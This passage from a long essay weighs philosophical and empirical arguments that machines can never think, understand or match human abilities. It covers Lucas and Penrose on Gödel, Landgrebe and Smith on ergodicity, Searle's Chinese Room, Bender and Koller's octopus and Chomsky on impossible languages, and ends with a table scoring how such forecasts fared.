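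Turing had already considered an argument like this. He doubted that people are free of such limits, and he pointed out that a person can beat only one machine at a time this way, while some other machine may be cleverer. Lucas replied that he only has to beat the machine proposed as a model of the mind. He was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which are better, and he admitted that the question the machine fails on is "niggling".

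His conclusion is much narrower than it sounds. He expected engineers to reproduce any single piece of mind-like behaviour one day, and often to outdo people at it. He also allowed that a sufficiently complicated machine might develop a mind of its own, though he would no longer count it as a machine. His argument therefore does not rule out an artificial mind made of electronic parts.

### Seeing that a system is consistent

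The standard reply, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that *G* is true if the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To know that *G* is true, a person must also know that the machine is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* calls it highly implausible that people can always tell whether a machine is consistent, and reports a wide consensus that arguments like Lucas's fail.

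An example that Lucas mentions for another purpose shows how hard it can be to know that a machine's Gödel sentence, *G*, is true. The logician Hartley Rogers had suggested a machine that provisionally accepts unproved statements, such as Fermat's last theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is greater than 2. Suppose a machine has ordinary arithmetic plus this theorem as an axiom. If the theorem were false, the machine could check a counterexample by multiplying it out and would contradict itself, which would make its *G* false. So anyone who knows that this machine's *G* is true also knows that Fermat's last theorem is true. Nobody knew that in 1961, and Andrew Wiles did not complete a proof until the 1990s.

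Experts can also misjudge whether their own systems are consistent. In 1932 the logician Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel that Gödel's incompleteness theorem might not apply to a system Church had designed. Two other logicians later proved that this system was inconsistent.

Putnam also suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine can prove every statement, including its own *G*. Lucas answered that people are fallible rather than inconsistent, because they withdraw a contradiction when they notice it. He thought a machine that corrected itself this way would still be subject to Gödel's theorem.

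He was wrong, because the theorem covers only machines that never take a statement back. A program could declare every formal system consistent, keep searching each one for a contradiction, and change its verdict if it found one. Its final verdict on every system would be correct, which is impossible for a program that can't change its verdicts. Nobody could be certain which of its verdicts were final, but the same is true of mathematicians' verdicts.

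Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, first published in 1967, argues that Lucas's argument equivocates about what the machine cannot do. Gödel's theorem implies that the machine cannot derive *G* from its own axioms by its own rules, but Lucas cannot do that either. He may be able to give an informal argument for *G*, which is a different task.

Benacerraf concluded that a person could well be a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, without being able to find out which one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, the program might be so complicated that nobody could work out its Gödel sentence, *G*. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help. They could perhaps write *G* down, but would still have to establish that the program was consistent.

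The same encyclopedia describes C. H. Whiteley's reply, which uses the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradicting themselves. If being unable to consistently assert one sentence about oneself were enough to show that something is a machine, it would show that Lucas is one too.

Gödel himself drew a more careful conclusion in a 1951 lecture, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. He believed the first but recognised that his theorem is compatible with both.

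### Penrose's version

Penrose defended an argument like Lucas's in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and added a new one in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In a reply to nine critics, Penrose (1996) complained that nearly all of them had missed the new argument, and restated it. It is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a formal system *F* contains every method of proof that people could in principle use. In short, "I am *F*."
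2. People's methods of proof are sound, meaning that they prove only truths. So if I am *F*, then *F* is sound, and so is *F*′, which is *F* with the extra assumption "I am *F*".
3. The Gödel statement of *F*′ is therefore true, and *F*′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just shown that it is true by assuming that I am *F*, and *F*′ is supposed to contain everything I can show on that assumption.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not *F*.

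The philosopher David Chalmers objected to the second step. He argued that believing that one's own reasoning is sound leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not one is a machine. Penrose replied that the contradiction disappears if the argument covers only simple statements that a particular computation never stops.

Even if that repair works, the argument still depends on human mathematics being sound. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed to Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which contained a mistake that mathematicians took eleven years to find. Penrose replied that such errors are correctable, and that he meant the ideal of what mathematicians can perceive in principle. He conceded that real mathematicians might conceivably be computers that fall short of this ideal, but wondered how a computer could strive for a standard that no computation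 can meet. The program that revises its verdicts about consistency is a simple example. No program can give the right verdict immediately every time, but this one gets closer to that standard the longer it runs.

Penrose also doubted that natural selection could have produced an algorithm for advanced mathematics, because such mathematics was of no use to our remote ancestors. He thought it more likely that selection had favoured a general ability to understand, and that this ability is not computational. The claim about selection is sensible, but a general ability to understand could just as well be computational.

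### Insight in 2026

Lucas's argument implies no failure that anyone would notice, since he expected machines to match people at any particular task. Penrose was bolder, and Time's *Those Computers Are Dummies* reports his view that computers will never have insights because they do not operate by quantum rules. His *Shadows of the Mind* includes an imaginary dialogue in which a robot mathematician discusses its own construction and Gödel's theorem with its maker. In 1996 Penrose wrote that he certainly did not believe a robot under computer control could talk so fluently and intelligently. He also expected that sensitive enough questioning would eventually expose most computers that lacked genuine understanding.

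The prediction about fluent dialogue has failed, because ordinary chatbots now discuss Gödel's theorem at length. The prediction about questioning is harder to judge because it sets no time limit, and a determined critic can still catch a chatbot in mistakes that few people would make. The most reasonable way to test the claim about insight is to read it as a prediction that computers will not find the new ideas that professional mathematicians need. The Riemann proof and the other results of 2026 show that this is false too. Penrose could reply that the machines found those ideas without insight, but then his claim would no longer be about what machines can do.

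Gödel's theorem did not rule out these results. Alpöge and Claude wrote their proof in Lean, a formal system, so a machine that listed every valid Lean proof in order of length would eventually have reached it. Nearly all published mathematics would also fit into one standard formal system. Machines had not found such proofs because the search was so large, which made the task difficult rather than impossible.

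### Ergodicity

Landgrebe and Smith first made their case in a book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025). Landgrebe is a scientist and entrepreneur who works on AI, and Smith is a philosopher. Their argument relies on ergodicity. A process is ergodic when following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. In a bottle of water at rest, for example, every molecule spends equal time in every part of the bottle, so following one long enough shows where all of them tend to be.

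They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average factor is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5 percent a round. But a typical player wins about as often as he loses, and a win followed by a loss multiplies his wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, or by √0.9 ≈ 0.95 per round. If everyone starts with $100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,000 because a few players win enormous amounts, while the typical player has 52 cents.

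Training an AI program minimises its average error on past examples. This average is a guide to future performance only if future cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are not ergodic, so the future will always differ from the training data, and good results in training do not guarantee good results later.

This is correct, but a program can succeed without a guarantee that it will. The gamble itself is easy to model and to play well. If the player stakes only a quarter of his wealth in each round, a win multiplies his wealth by 1.125 and a loss multiplies it by 0.9.

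| | Stake everything | Stake a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Average factor per round | 1.05 | 1.0125 |
| Typical factor per round | 0.949 | 1.006 |
| Typical result of $100 after 100 rounds | $0.52 | $186 |

A program could learn this policy from records of past rounds. It could not predict the next toss or anybody's eventual wealth, but the policy doesn't require either prediction. Landgrebe and Smith say that their simple example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack such regular patterns. If so, the obstacle is the lack of patterns, and knowing whether a system is ergodic is not enough to tell whether a program can cope with it.

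People also learn from the past, and they enter a new situation with years of experience and a brain that evolved in earlier environments. Landgrebe and Smith nonetheless write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they define intelligence as this ability. If past experience and evolution are enough for people, the changing world is not by itself a reason why a trained machine must fail.

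### From complex systems to machines

The full argument has four premises:

1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings. Such a system keeps evolving, depends on context and has no fixed set of possible states.
2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. Computers can only run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
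4. Intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to function, so a partial model is not enough.

Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no program will ever reproduce human intelligence. Their first premise, that human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, is plausible. Their second is that complex systems can't be modelled mathematically well enough to reproduce their behaviour. This is a fair description of science today, although "never" would need more support. Their third premise, that a computer can reproduce a system only by running a mathematical model of it, is true if a trained neural network counts as a model. Landgrebe and Smith do count it as one, and they accept that language models are partial models of language.

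Landgrebe and Smith answer one objection to the second premise. In 1989 mathematicians proved that a network with a single layer of units between input and output can, given enough units, approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, some network can reproduce it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem does not show that training will find the right weights, that real situations do not stay inside a fixed region, and that there may be no stable function to approximate. The first reply is clearly correct. They accept that the capacity of networks is not the obstacle, so their argument, like the one about Dr. Ingenia, depends on whether anyone can find the right program.

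The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, which has little support. Landgrebe and Smith point out that drugs and neurological diseases seriously impair thought even though they disturb only part of the brain's functioning. This shows that a brain needs most of its parts, but not that another device needs the same parts to do the same job. For example, a high fever impairs a person's arithmetic, but a pocket calculator can do arithmetic without modeling body temperature.

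### Benchmarks, storms and proofs

The obvious challenge to the fourth premise is what AI can already do. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the test scores are unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from real software projects on which the best models scored about 80 percent. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after its staff examined 138 tasks that a strong model did not consistently solve and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, a strong sign that the tasks had been in their training data. On a newer test that used private code, leading models at first scored about 23 percent.

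These are good reasons to distrust that benchmark, but not all of them suggest that it overstates models' abilities, since some of the flawed tasks rejected correct solutions. Landgrebe and Smith also note that the newer test was deliberately harder, so contamination explains only part of the gap. They write that bad benchmarks weaken the evidence for general intelligence in machines but are not evidence that it is impossible.

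They do, however, predict that machines will fail tests on constantly renewed material that was absent from training, because, they argue, machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this reason is false, since almost any long paragraph a user types is a new sequence. The more reasonable version is that machines cannot solve problems of a kind whose solutions they have not seen.

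The open mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 count against that version, because contamination cannot explain the solutions. Landgrebe and Smith's paper, dated 9 October 2026, does not discuss OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations from a month earlier. They could reasonably reply that mathematics follows explicit rules and so is not a complex system in their sense, but they would then have to give up the general claim about unseen material.

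The weather is a better test of the rest of the argument, because Landgrebe and Smith count all of inanimate nature as complex and non-ergodic. A hurricane exchanges heat with the ocean, interacts with surrounding winds and never exactly repeats an earlier storm. AI weather models learn from records of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics step by step. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, November 2026) reports that three-day forecasts by Google DeepMind's model are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, compares the model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. In the 2026 season up to 6 September, the model predicted storm paths better, by as much as 30 percent five days ahead.

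Landgrebe and Smith can call this a partial model for a limited purpose, which their second premise allows. But then a partial model is enough to match or beat experts at predicting a complex system, and the same could be true of translating, programming or diagnosing illness. They would have to show that some human ability is different, and explain why. The best candidate is the ability they emphasise, adapting to any new situation in an open-ended world. Hurricane forecasts and proofs don't test this ability, and today's models are still uneven at it. But that unevenness doesn't show that the whole mind has to be modelled before any machine can adapt as people do, which Landgrebe and Smith still need to argue.

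### The brain as an existence proof

A common answer to all arguments of this kind is that the human brain is a physical object and is intelligent. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts. If ordinary matter arranged as a brain can think, no law of nature forbids thinking matter, and people might one day build something that thinks. This refutes any claim that no physical device can be intelligent.

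To show that a digital computer can be intelligent, people add what is often called the simulation argument. In the version Landgrebe and Smith discuss, the premises are that the brain is a finite physical system, that it obeys physical laws, and that a suitable computer can simulate any such system as precisely as one likes. The physicist David Deutsch proposed the last premise in 1985, with a quantum computer as the simulating machine. If it is true, a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does.

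Lucas can accept most of this, because he allowed that people might build minds, but he would deny that the result was a machine. Dreyfus also conceded that digital simulation of a brain was possible in principle, although he thought it impractical.

Penrose agrees that the brain is physical but denies that a computer can simulate it. He believes that the brain uses processes no computer can reproduce, and that a future theory uniting quantum physics with the physics of large objects will describe them. An ordinary quantum computer could not reproduce them either, because it can compute only what a conventional computer could, given enough time. Penrose admits that nobody has discovered this theory yet. His main reason for expecting it to describe such processes is the argument from Gödel's theorem, so if that argument fails, his view has little support. Even if he is right, engineers might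 build a device that uses the same physics.

Landgrebe and Smith are also materialists, and they do not claim that the brain's behaviour is uncomputable. They give three replies to the simulation argument. The first, that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture rather than a theorem, is true, though no known physical process clearly violates the principle. The second is that nobody could obtain the equations and the starting state for about 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles and their surroundings. This is a strong objection to copying a brain particle by particle, since storing a single byte for each particle would take a hundred trillion one-terabyte drives. But it applies only to that method. Evolution produced brains without equations, by keeping variations that worked, and training also improves a program without anybody describing the result in advance.

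Their third reply is that an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system and could not predict an open world. But a machine does not need to predict the world, or what any particular person will do, to be intelligent, since people cannot do that either. A simulation would have human-level intelligence if it responded to events as one possible person would.

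The existence proof puts an upper limit on the material and energy that a thinking device needs, but not on the effort or time needed to discover how to build one. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to the human brain, and nobody knows how much of that search engineers can skip. The brain's existence also does not show how much of its detail matters. A machine that had to imitate every molecule would be far out of reach, while one that needed only a few general principles might be within reach. The sun is a similar existence proof for nuclear fusion. Physicists worked out in the 1930s how fusion powers it, and in 2026 there is still no commercial fusion power station.

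## Arguments that machines do not understand, whatever they do

Penrose expected that enough questioning would expose a computer that did not understand. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) gives the best-known argument that computers do not understand. Unlike Penrose, Searle assumes that the machine answers questions as well as a person, and argues that it would still understand nothing.

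### The Chinese Room

Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People can infer without being told that he didn't eat it, and Schank's program could give the same answer. Some researchers concluded that a program like this literally understood the story.

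Searle imagined doing the program's work himself. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching Chinese symbols with each other by their shapes. People pass him more symbols, and he follows the rules to find out which ones to pass back. Unknown to him, the symbols coming in are stories and questions, and the symbols going out are answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. The argument has three premises:

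1. A program consists only of rules for handling symbols by their form.
2. A person could follow any such rules without understanding what the symbols mean.
3. A computer running the program has nothing relevant to understanding that this person lacks.

Searle concludes that running a program is never enough, by itself, to produce understanding.

The systems reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the scraps of paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A defender can say that the man's head now contains two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replies that the English system knows the story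 is about hamburgers, while the Chinese system "knows" only which squiggle follows which.

That answer assumes what Searle has to prove, since the dispute is about whether the second system knows anything about hamburgers. He makes the same complaint about his opponents, and he is partly right, because their main evidence that the system understands is that its answers are perfect. Imagining a man leafing through a rulebook also understates the amount of work involved. The small language model that Sikka and Sikka measured performs about 109 billion operations in one pass. A person doing one operation a second without sleeping would need about 3,500 years to produce the first token of a reply. Both sides' intuitions about what such a process could understand are probably weak evidence.

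The robot reply, from Yale, is that a computer would understand if it were put in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, because its symbols would then be connected to real things. Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. He adds that anyone who thinks the robot understands because of its connections to the world has conceded his main point, that the program alone was not enough.

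### From understanding to performance

Searle thought it obvious that machines can think, because people are machines of a kind, and he thought an artificial machine could too if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He did not object to using computers as tools for studying the mind. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes his target as functionalism, the view that mental states depend on the causal roles they play and not on the material that plays them.

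In the Chinese Room argument, Searle grants the machine perfect answers, so no benchmark result can refute the argument, and it gives no date for any ability. Armstrong and colleagues, who observe that people often think no predictions follow from the argument, extract some from the intuitions behind it. These are mostly criticisms of the AI research of Searle's time.

The argument becomes a forecast only with the added premise that anything without understanding will fail at some task, such as translating a contract. The Chinese Room does not support this premise, because the man in it makes no mistakes even though he understands no Chinese. Citing Searle to show that AI will never replace translators therefore contradicts his example.

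### Lovelace and originality

Arguments about originality can work in the same way. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Babbage's Analytical Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". In the same notes, she suggested that it might compose music of any complexity if people could express the relations between musical notes in a form it could use. The two statements are easier to reconcile if the first is about where the music comes from rather than what the machine could produce.

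Turing considered a version of Lovelace's objection in which a machine can never take people by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, because he had not worked out everything that followed from his own instructions. He expected critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and was no credit to the machine. He noted that this led back to the argument from consciousness. He also asked how anyone could be sure that their own original work had not grown from what they had been taught.

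The claim that computers never produce ideas new to people is about behaviour, and it is false. In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a winning move that it estimated a human would choose one time in ten thousand. Claude suggested the chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof. Someone can still credit the programmers, or the people who wrote the training text. No list of discoveries would refute that view, and holding it does not imply that the discoveries will stop.

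### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on form, such as written text, cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. Understanding an expression is working out what the speaker meant, and they argue that a system cannot learn to do this from text because text contains only the expressions. They add a premise about performance by predicting that such a system would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", whether or not passing would have shown intelligence.

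In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. The octopus has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

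Bender and Koller think the octopus might manage small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote in similar situations. When A is running from an angry bear, has only a couple of sticks, and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus has no useful advice.

The strongest reason "Climbing towards NLU" gives for expecting failure is that people constantly talk about new things, so the octopus "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". But a system that learned from text how to work out replies would not need to memorise them. Bar-Hillel came close to making the same mistake about the eight chairs.

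They also point out that children do not learn a language from form alone. Dutch children who watched German television did not pick up German, and American babies learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a speaker in person but not from recordings. This is good evidence about how children learn, but it doesn't show that a system with far more text must learn the same way.

Bender and Koller tried their examples on GPT-2. One of its suggestions for the person facing the bear was to punch it with a stick and run to the store. Its completions of "Three plus five equals" included seven, six, ten and five. They argued that this arithmetic problem was beyond any pure language model.

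That claim had already failed when they presented the paper in July 2020. In May, OpenAI had reported that GPT-3, trained only to predict text, solved all 2,000 two-digit additions in a test after seeing a few examples. It also solved about 80 percent of three-digit additions, and the researchers found fewer than 1 percent of those problems in its training text. Today's chatbots also give sensible advice about the bear. They usually ask what kind it is, since the standard American advice is to fight back if a black bear attacks but play dead if a grizzly does.

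Bender and Koller wrote that the amount of text was irrelevant, so a defender can't appeal to the fact that the octopus had read only two people's messages while a chatbot has read a large part of the internet, including pages about bears. A better defence is that today's chatbots also learn from sources other than text, such as images, people's ratings and the results of running programs. Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn meaning from such sources. But this defence doesn't save the claim about addition, and it puts current chatbots outside the argument's scope, so the argument can't be used to forecast what they will do.

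Two of their tests are much stricter. In one, a model learns from Java programs alone, without ever seeing what any program outputs, and must then work out the output of a new one. In the other, it learns from text and photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and must then answer questions about a photograph. Nobody seems to have run either test at scale in exactly this form. In 2022, researchers led by Jack Merullo at Brown University showed that a single linear map from an image network was enough for a text-only language model to describe pictures. They trained the map on captioned photographs, which the second test rules out, but the result suggests that the model had learned more about the visible world from text than the octopus story implies.

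*To Dissect an Octopus* takes the question to be whether the octopus can keep up the pretence indefinitely. This reading makes the prediction nearly impossible to refute, because anyone can say that a test the machine passed was too short or not sensitive enough.

Bender and Koller also consider translation programs that learn from separate texts in two languages, without any translated examples. If these became as accurate as programs trained on translations, they write, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they would then infer that accurate translation does not require understanding, whereas Bar-Hillel had started from the premise that it does. Their reply is consistent, but no prediction about translation then follows from their argument, and a defender could give the same reply about any other task that a text-only system learned to do.

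### Possible and impossible languages

The linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors made a claim specific enough to test in experiments. In *Noam Chomsky: The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) argue that children are born with a universal grammar that limits which languages they can learn. According to the essay, programs like ChatGPT have no such limits and learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". Fortune (2023) presented the essay as a view about what the technology might never be capable of, including original and thoughtful discussion.

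Many linguists think human grammar never depends on counting words. To turn "The dog will bark" into a question, an English speaker moves "will", the third word, to the front. In "The dog in the corner will bark", the speaker still moves "will", although it is now the sixth word. The rule depends on how the words group into phrases, and no known language has a rule such as "move the third word".

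In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) made impossible languages by altering English text in three ways. They shuffled the words of each sentence, either at random or by a fixed rule. They reversed all or part of each sentence. They took the ending off verbs and put a marker four words later, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf S". For comparison, they made a version with the marker right after the verb. They trained five small GPT-2 models from scratch on each language, each with a different random starting point, and measured perplexity on new sentences. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

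The models learned ordinary English best. They had the most trouble with random shuffles, followed by shuffles with a fixed order for each sentence length. Their results on the reversed languages were much closer to those on English, and their results on the languages with displaced markers differed only slightly from those on the control. In a closer test, the models predicted the marker better when it came right after the verb, although they also learned the counting rule fairly well.

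Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same results. A random shuffle has no order to learn, and a different shuffle for each sentence length is like many languages at once, so any learner would find both hard. They think the important finding is that the models learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English. Chomsky and colleagues cited an earlier experiment by the same two researchers to support their claim.

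Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, objects that the marker test compares a marker four words away from the verb with one next to it, so distance alone may explain the models' difficulty. A fairer test would compare two rules that both move the marker away from the verb, one by counting words and the other by phrase structure. The phrase rule might put the marker after the object, as in "He clean the bookshelf S with glee", while the counting rule gives "He clean the bookshelf with glee S".

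Attempts to repeat the experiment in other languages have given conflicting results. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, tested 12 languages and found that GPT-2 learned each one better than its altered versions, except for one altered version of Italian, which it learned about as well as the original. But some real languages, including Russian and Arabic, were harder for GPT-2 to learn than English with the words shuffled in groups of three. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, compared 54 pairs of real and altered languages in nine languages. The real language was easier in 28 pairs, and chance alone would give 27 on average. They divided text into tokens differently and used different training settings, which they say might explain the disagreement. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), GPT-2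 learned a language with an odd-or-even rule for negation about as well as English, but did worse on reversed English.

Larger models are less sensitive to most of these changes. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, measured how much higher perplexity was on each altered language than on the matching unaltered text:

| Change to English | GPT-2 (0.1 billion weights) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
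|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 84% | 34% | 39% |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58% | 22% | 17% |
| Even-numbered tokens first, then odd | 30% | 13% | 10% |
| Part of the sentence reversed | 10% | 6% | 3% |
| Marker four words after the verb | 33% | 2% | 1% |

The Qwen models had already learned from a huge amount of ordinary text before the researchers trained them on the altered languages. The models may have been learning to convert those languages back into ordinary ones, which is easier than learning the altered languages from scratch.

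Taken literally, "equal facility" is false, because no learner can predict a random order. For languages with rules that a model can learn, Chomsky and colleagues were closer to the truth than the first headline result suggested, especially for large models. It is less clear that people are so different from models. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply by researchers who worked on the GPT-2 experiment, points out that volunteers in a 2003 study learned an impossible version of Italian about as fast and as accurately as the real one. Hunter allows for this, since people may solve such puzzles with mental abilities other than those they use for language. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, Kallini and Potts (2025) suggest treating language learning as a matter of degree and using the models' successes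 and failures to study what makes a language learnable.

The answer matters for theories of how children learn, but learning backwards English easily does not make a model worse at ordinary English. Chomsky and colleagues could infer a limit on performance from "equal facility" only by assuming that a learner without built-in restrictions cannot find good explanations. They concluded that machine-learning predictions "will always be superficial and dubious". They suggested that a program might well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John refuses to talk to people. Current chatbots read it correctly, and forecasters now rely on machine learning to predict the paths of hurricanes.

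### A question to ask of any such argument

Readers can test an argument of this kind by asking whether its author would withdraw it if a machine did the task perfectly. Somebody might say that a program can never do a therapist's job because it doesn't care about its patients. If a program's patients recovered as often as those of the best therapists, the speaker might admit being wrong. In that case the claim was a forecast, and it needed evidence that patients recover because their therapist cares. Or the speaker might say that patients deserve somebody who cares, however well they recover. That may be a good reason to prefer human therapists, but it isn't evidence of when a program will match their results.

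Arguments that are not about performance can still matter a great deal for moral status, which is whether people owe something to a being for its own sake. If Searle is right, running the right program is not enough to make a robot feel anything, so a robot that screams when somebody hits it may feel nothing. If the systems reply is right, the robot might be suffering. Better performance would not settle which is right, so people could build machines that do every job perfectly and still not know whether those machines can be harmed.

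## How far each kind of claim should move a forecast

An argument that sets no limit on a machine's performance, such as Searle's, should not change forecasts of that performance. Most other claims about what machines cannot do have some bearing on forecasts. The table gives a verdict on each of the best-known claims, both as stated and as a forecast.

| Claim | Kind | True as stated? | Did the forecast come true? |
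|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel, 1960: no program will match a qualified translator | Hardness | Of the programs of 1960 | No, after about six decades |
| Dreyfus, 1965: digital computers cannot handle everyday language | Hardness | Of the programs of 1965 | No, after several decades |
| Lighthill, 1973: no general-purpose AI before 2000 | Hardness | Yes | Yes |
| Hut, 1997: Go may take a hundred years | Hardness | Of the programs of 1997 | No, after 19 years |
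| Levy and Murnane, 2004: nobody will find the rules for a left turn | Hardness | Probably | No, as a forecast about driving |
| Marcus, 2020: GPT-2's failures call for a different approach | Hardness | The failures were real | Mostly no |
| Kambhampati and colleagues, 2024: language models can't plan | Hardness | Mostly | No, after seven months |
| Litt, 2025: no AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is clearly in view | Hardness | Yes | No, if it meant decades |
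| Cryptographers: nobody can break AES | Hardness | Yes | Yes, so far |
| Perfect chess and Go take exponential time on large boards | Formal | Yes | No, as a forecast about beating champions |
| Minsky and Papert, 1969: perceptrons with small detectors cannot compute parity | Formal | Yes | No, as a forecast about deeper networks |
| Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022: one pass through a transformer cannot follow long chains of steps | Formal | Yes, given a standard conjecture | No, as a forecast about chatbots |
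| Xu and colleagues, 2024: hallucination is inevitable | Formal | Yes, by their definition | Gives no rate to check |
| Van Rooij and colleagues, 2024: nobody can learn human-level AI from data in a realistic time | Formal | Not shown for human behaviour | Undecided |
| Lucas, 1961: no machine is a complete model of a mind | Conceptual | Not shown | Predicts no particular failure |
| Searle, 1980: running a program is not enough for understanding | Conceptual | Disputed | Makes no forecast |
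| Penrose, 1996: no computer will talk fluently about its own reasoning | Conceptual | Not shown | No |
| Bender and Koller, 2020: simple arithmetic is beyond a pure language model | Conceptual | No | No |
| Landgrebe and Smith, 2026: no program will reproduce human intelligence | Conceptual | Not shown | Undecided |

All nine hardness observations were right, or mostly right, about the methods of their day. Seven of the nine forecasts that people drew from them failed, after anything from seven months to six decades.

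The table's failure rate of seven in nine is not a reliable guide to how often such forecasts fail. These claims are famous partly because machines proved them wrong, and people rarely write articles when a machine still can't do what an expert said it couldn't. Claims that contain the word "never" can fail but can't come true by a given date, so even if most of them are correct, the table can list them only as failed or undecided. Lighthill's forecast could be marked "yes" because he named an end date.

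A table of famous promises would look just as bad. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu checked the predictions of Zitron, the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had come across. In November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow, but all three companies' revenues grew by at least 15 percent in 2025. Luu rated Zitron's reasoning as about average for the futurists in an earlier review, whose promises of rapid progress had mostly failed. Luu chose Zitron because he was prominent, so his record is not much evidence about sceptics in general.

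### Forecasts in bulk

This is less of a problem with larger collections of forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, drawn from a database of 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. The predicted date tended to move later as time passed, whereas the predicted wait should have shortened if forecasters were converging on a real date. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his guess for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994.

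Because of a spreadsheet error, Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's. People still repeat this claim, although the research group AI Impacts explains the error in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* and Armstrong and Sotala agree that it was one. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, AI Impacts divides the same predictions among AI researchers, people working specifically on human-level AI, futurists and others, and finds that the groups look fairly different.

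The database is also a narrow sample. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the individual forecasts in one version of it came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. It contains only three forecasts made between 1971 and 1992. Muehlhauser says hopes for human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and most researchers then became cautious. The boom of the early 1980s mainly involved programs that gave expert advice on one narrow subject. Optimists may also be overrepresented in such collections. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that optimistic people are more likely to become AI experts, and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

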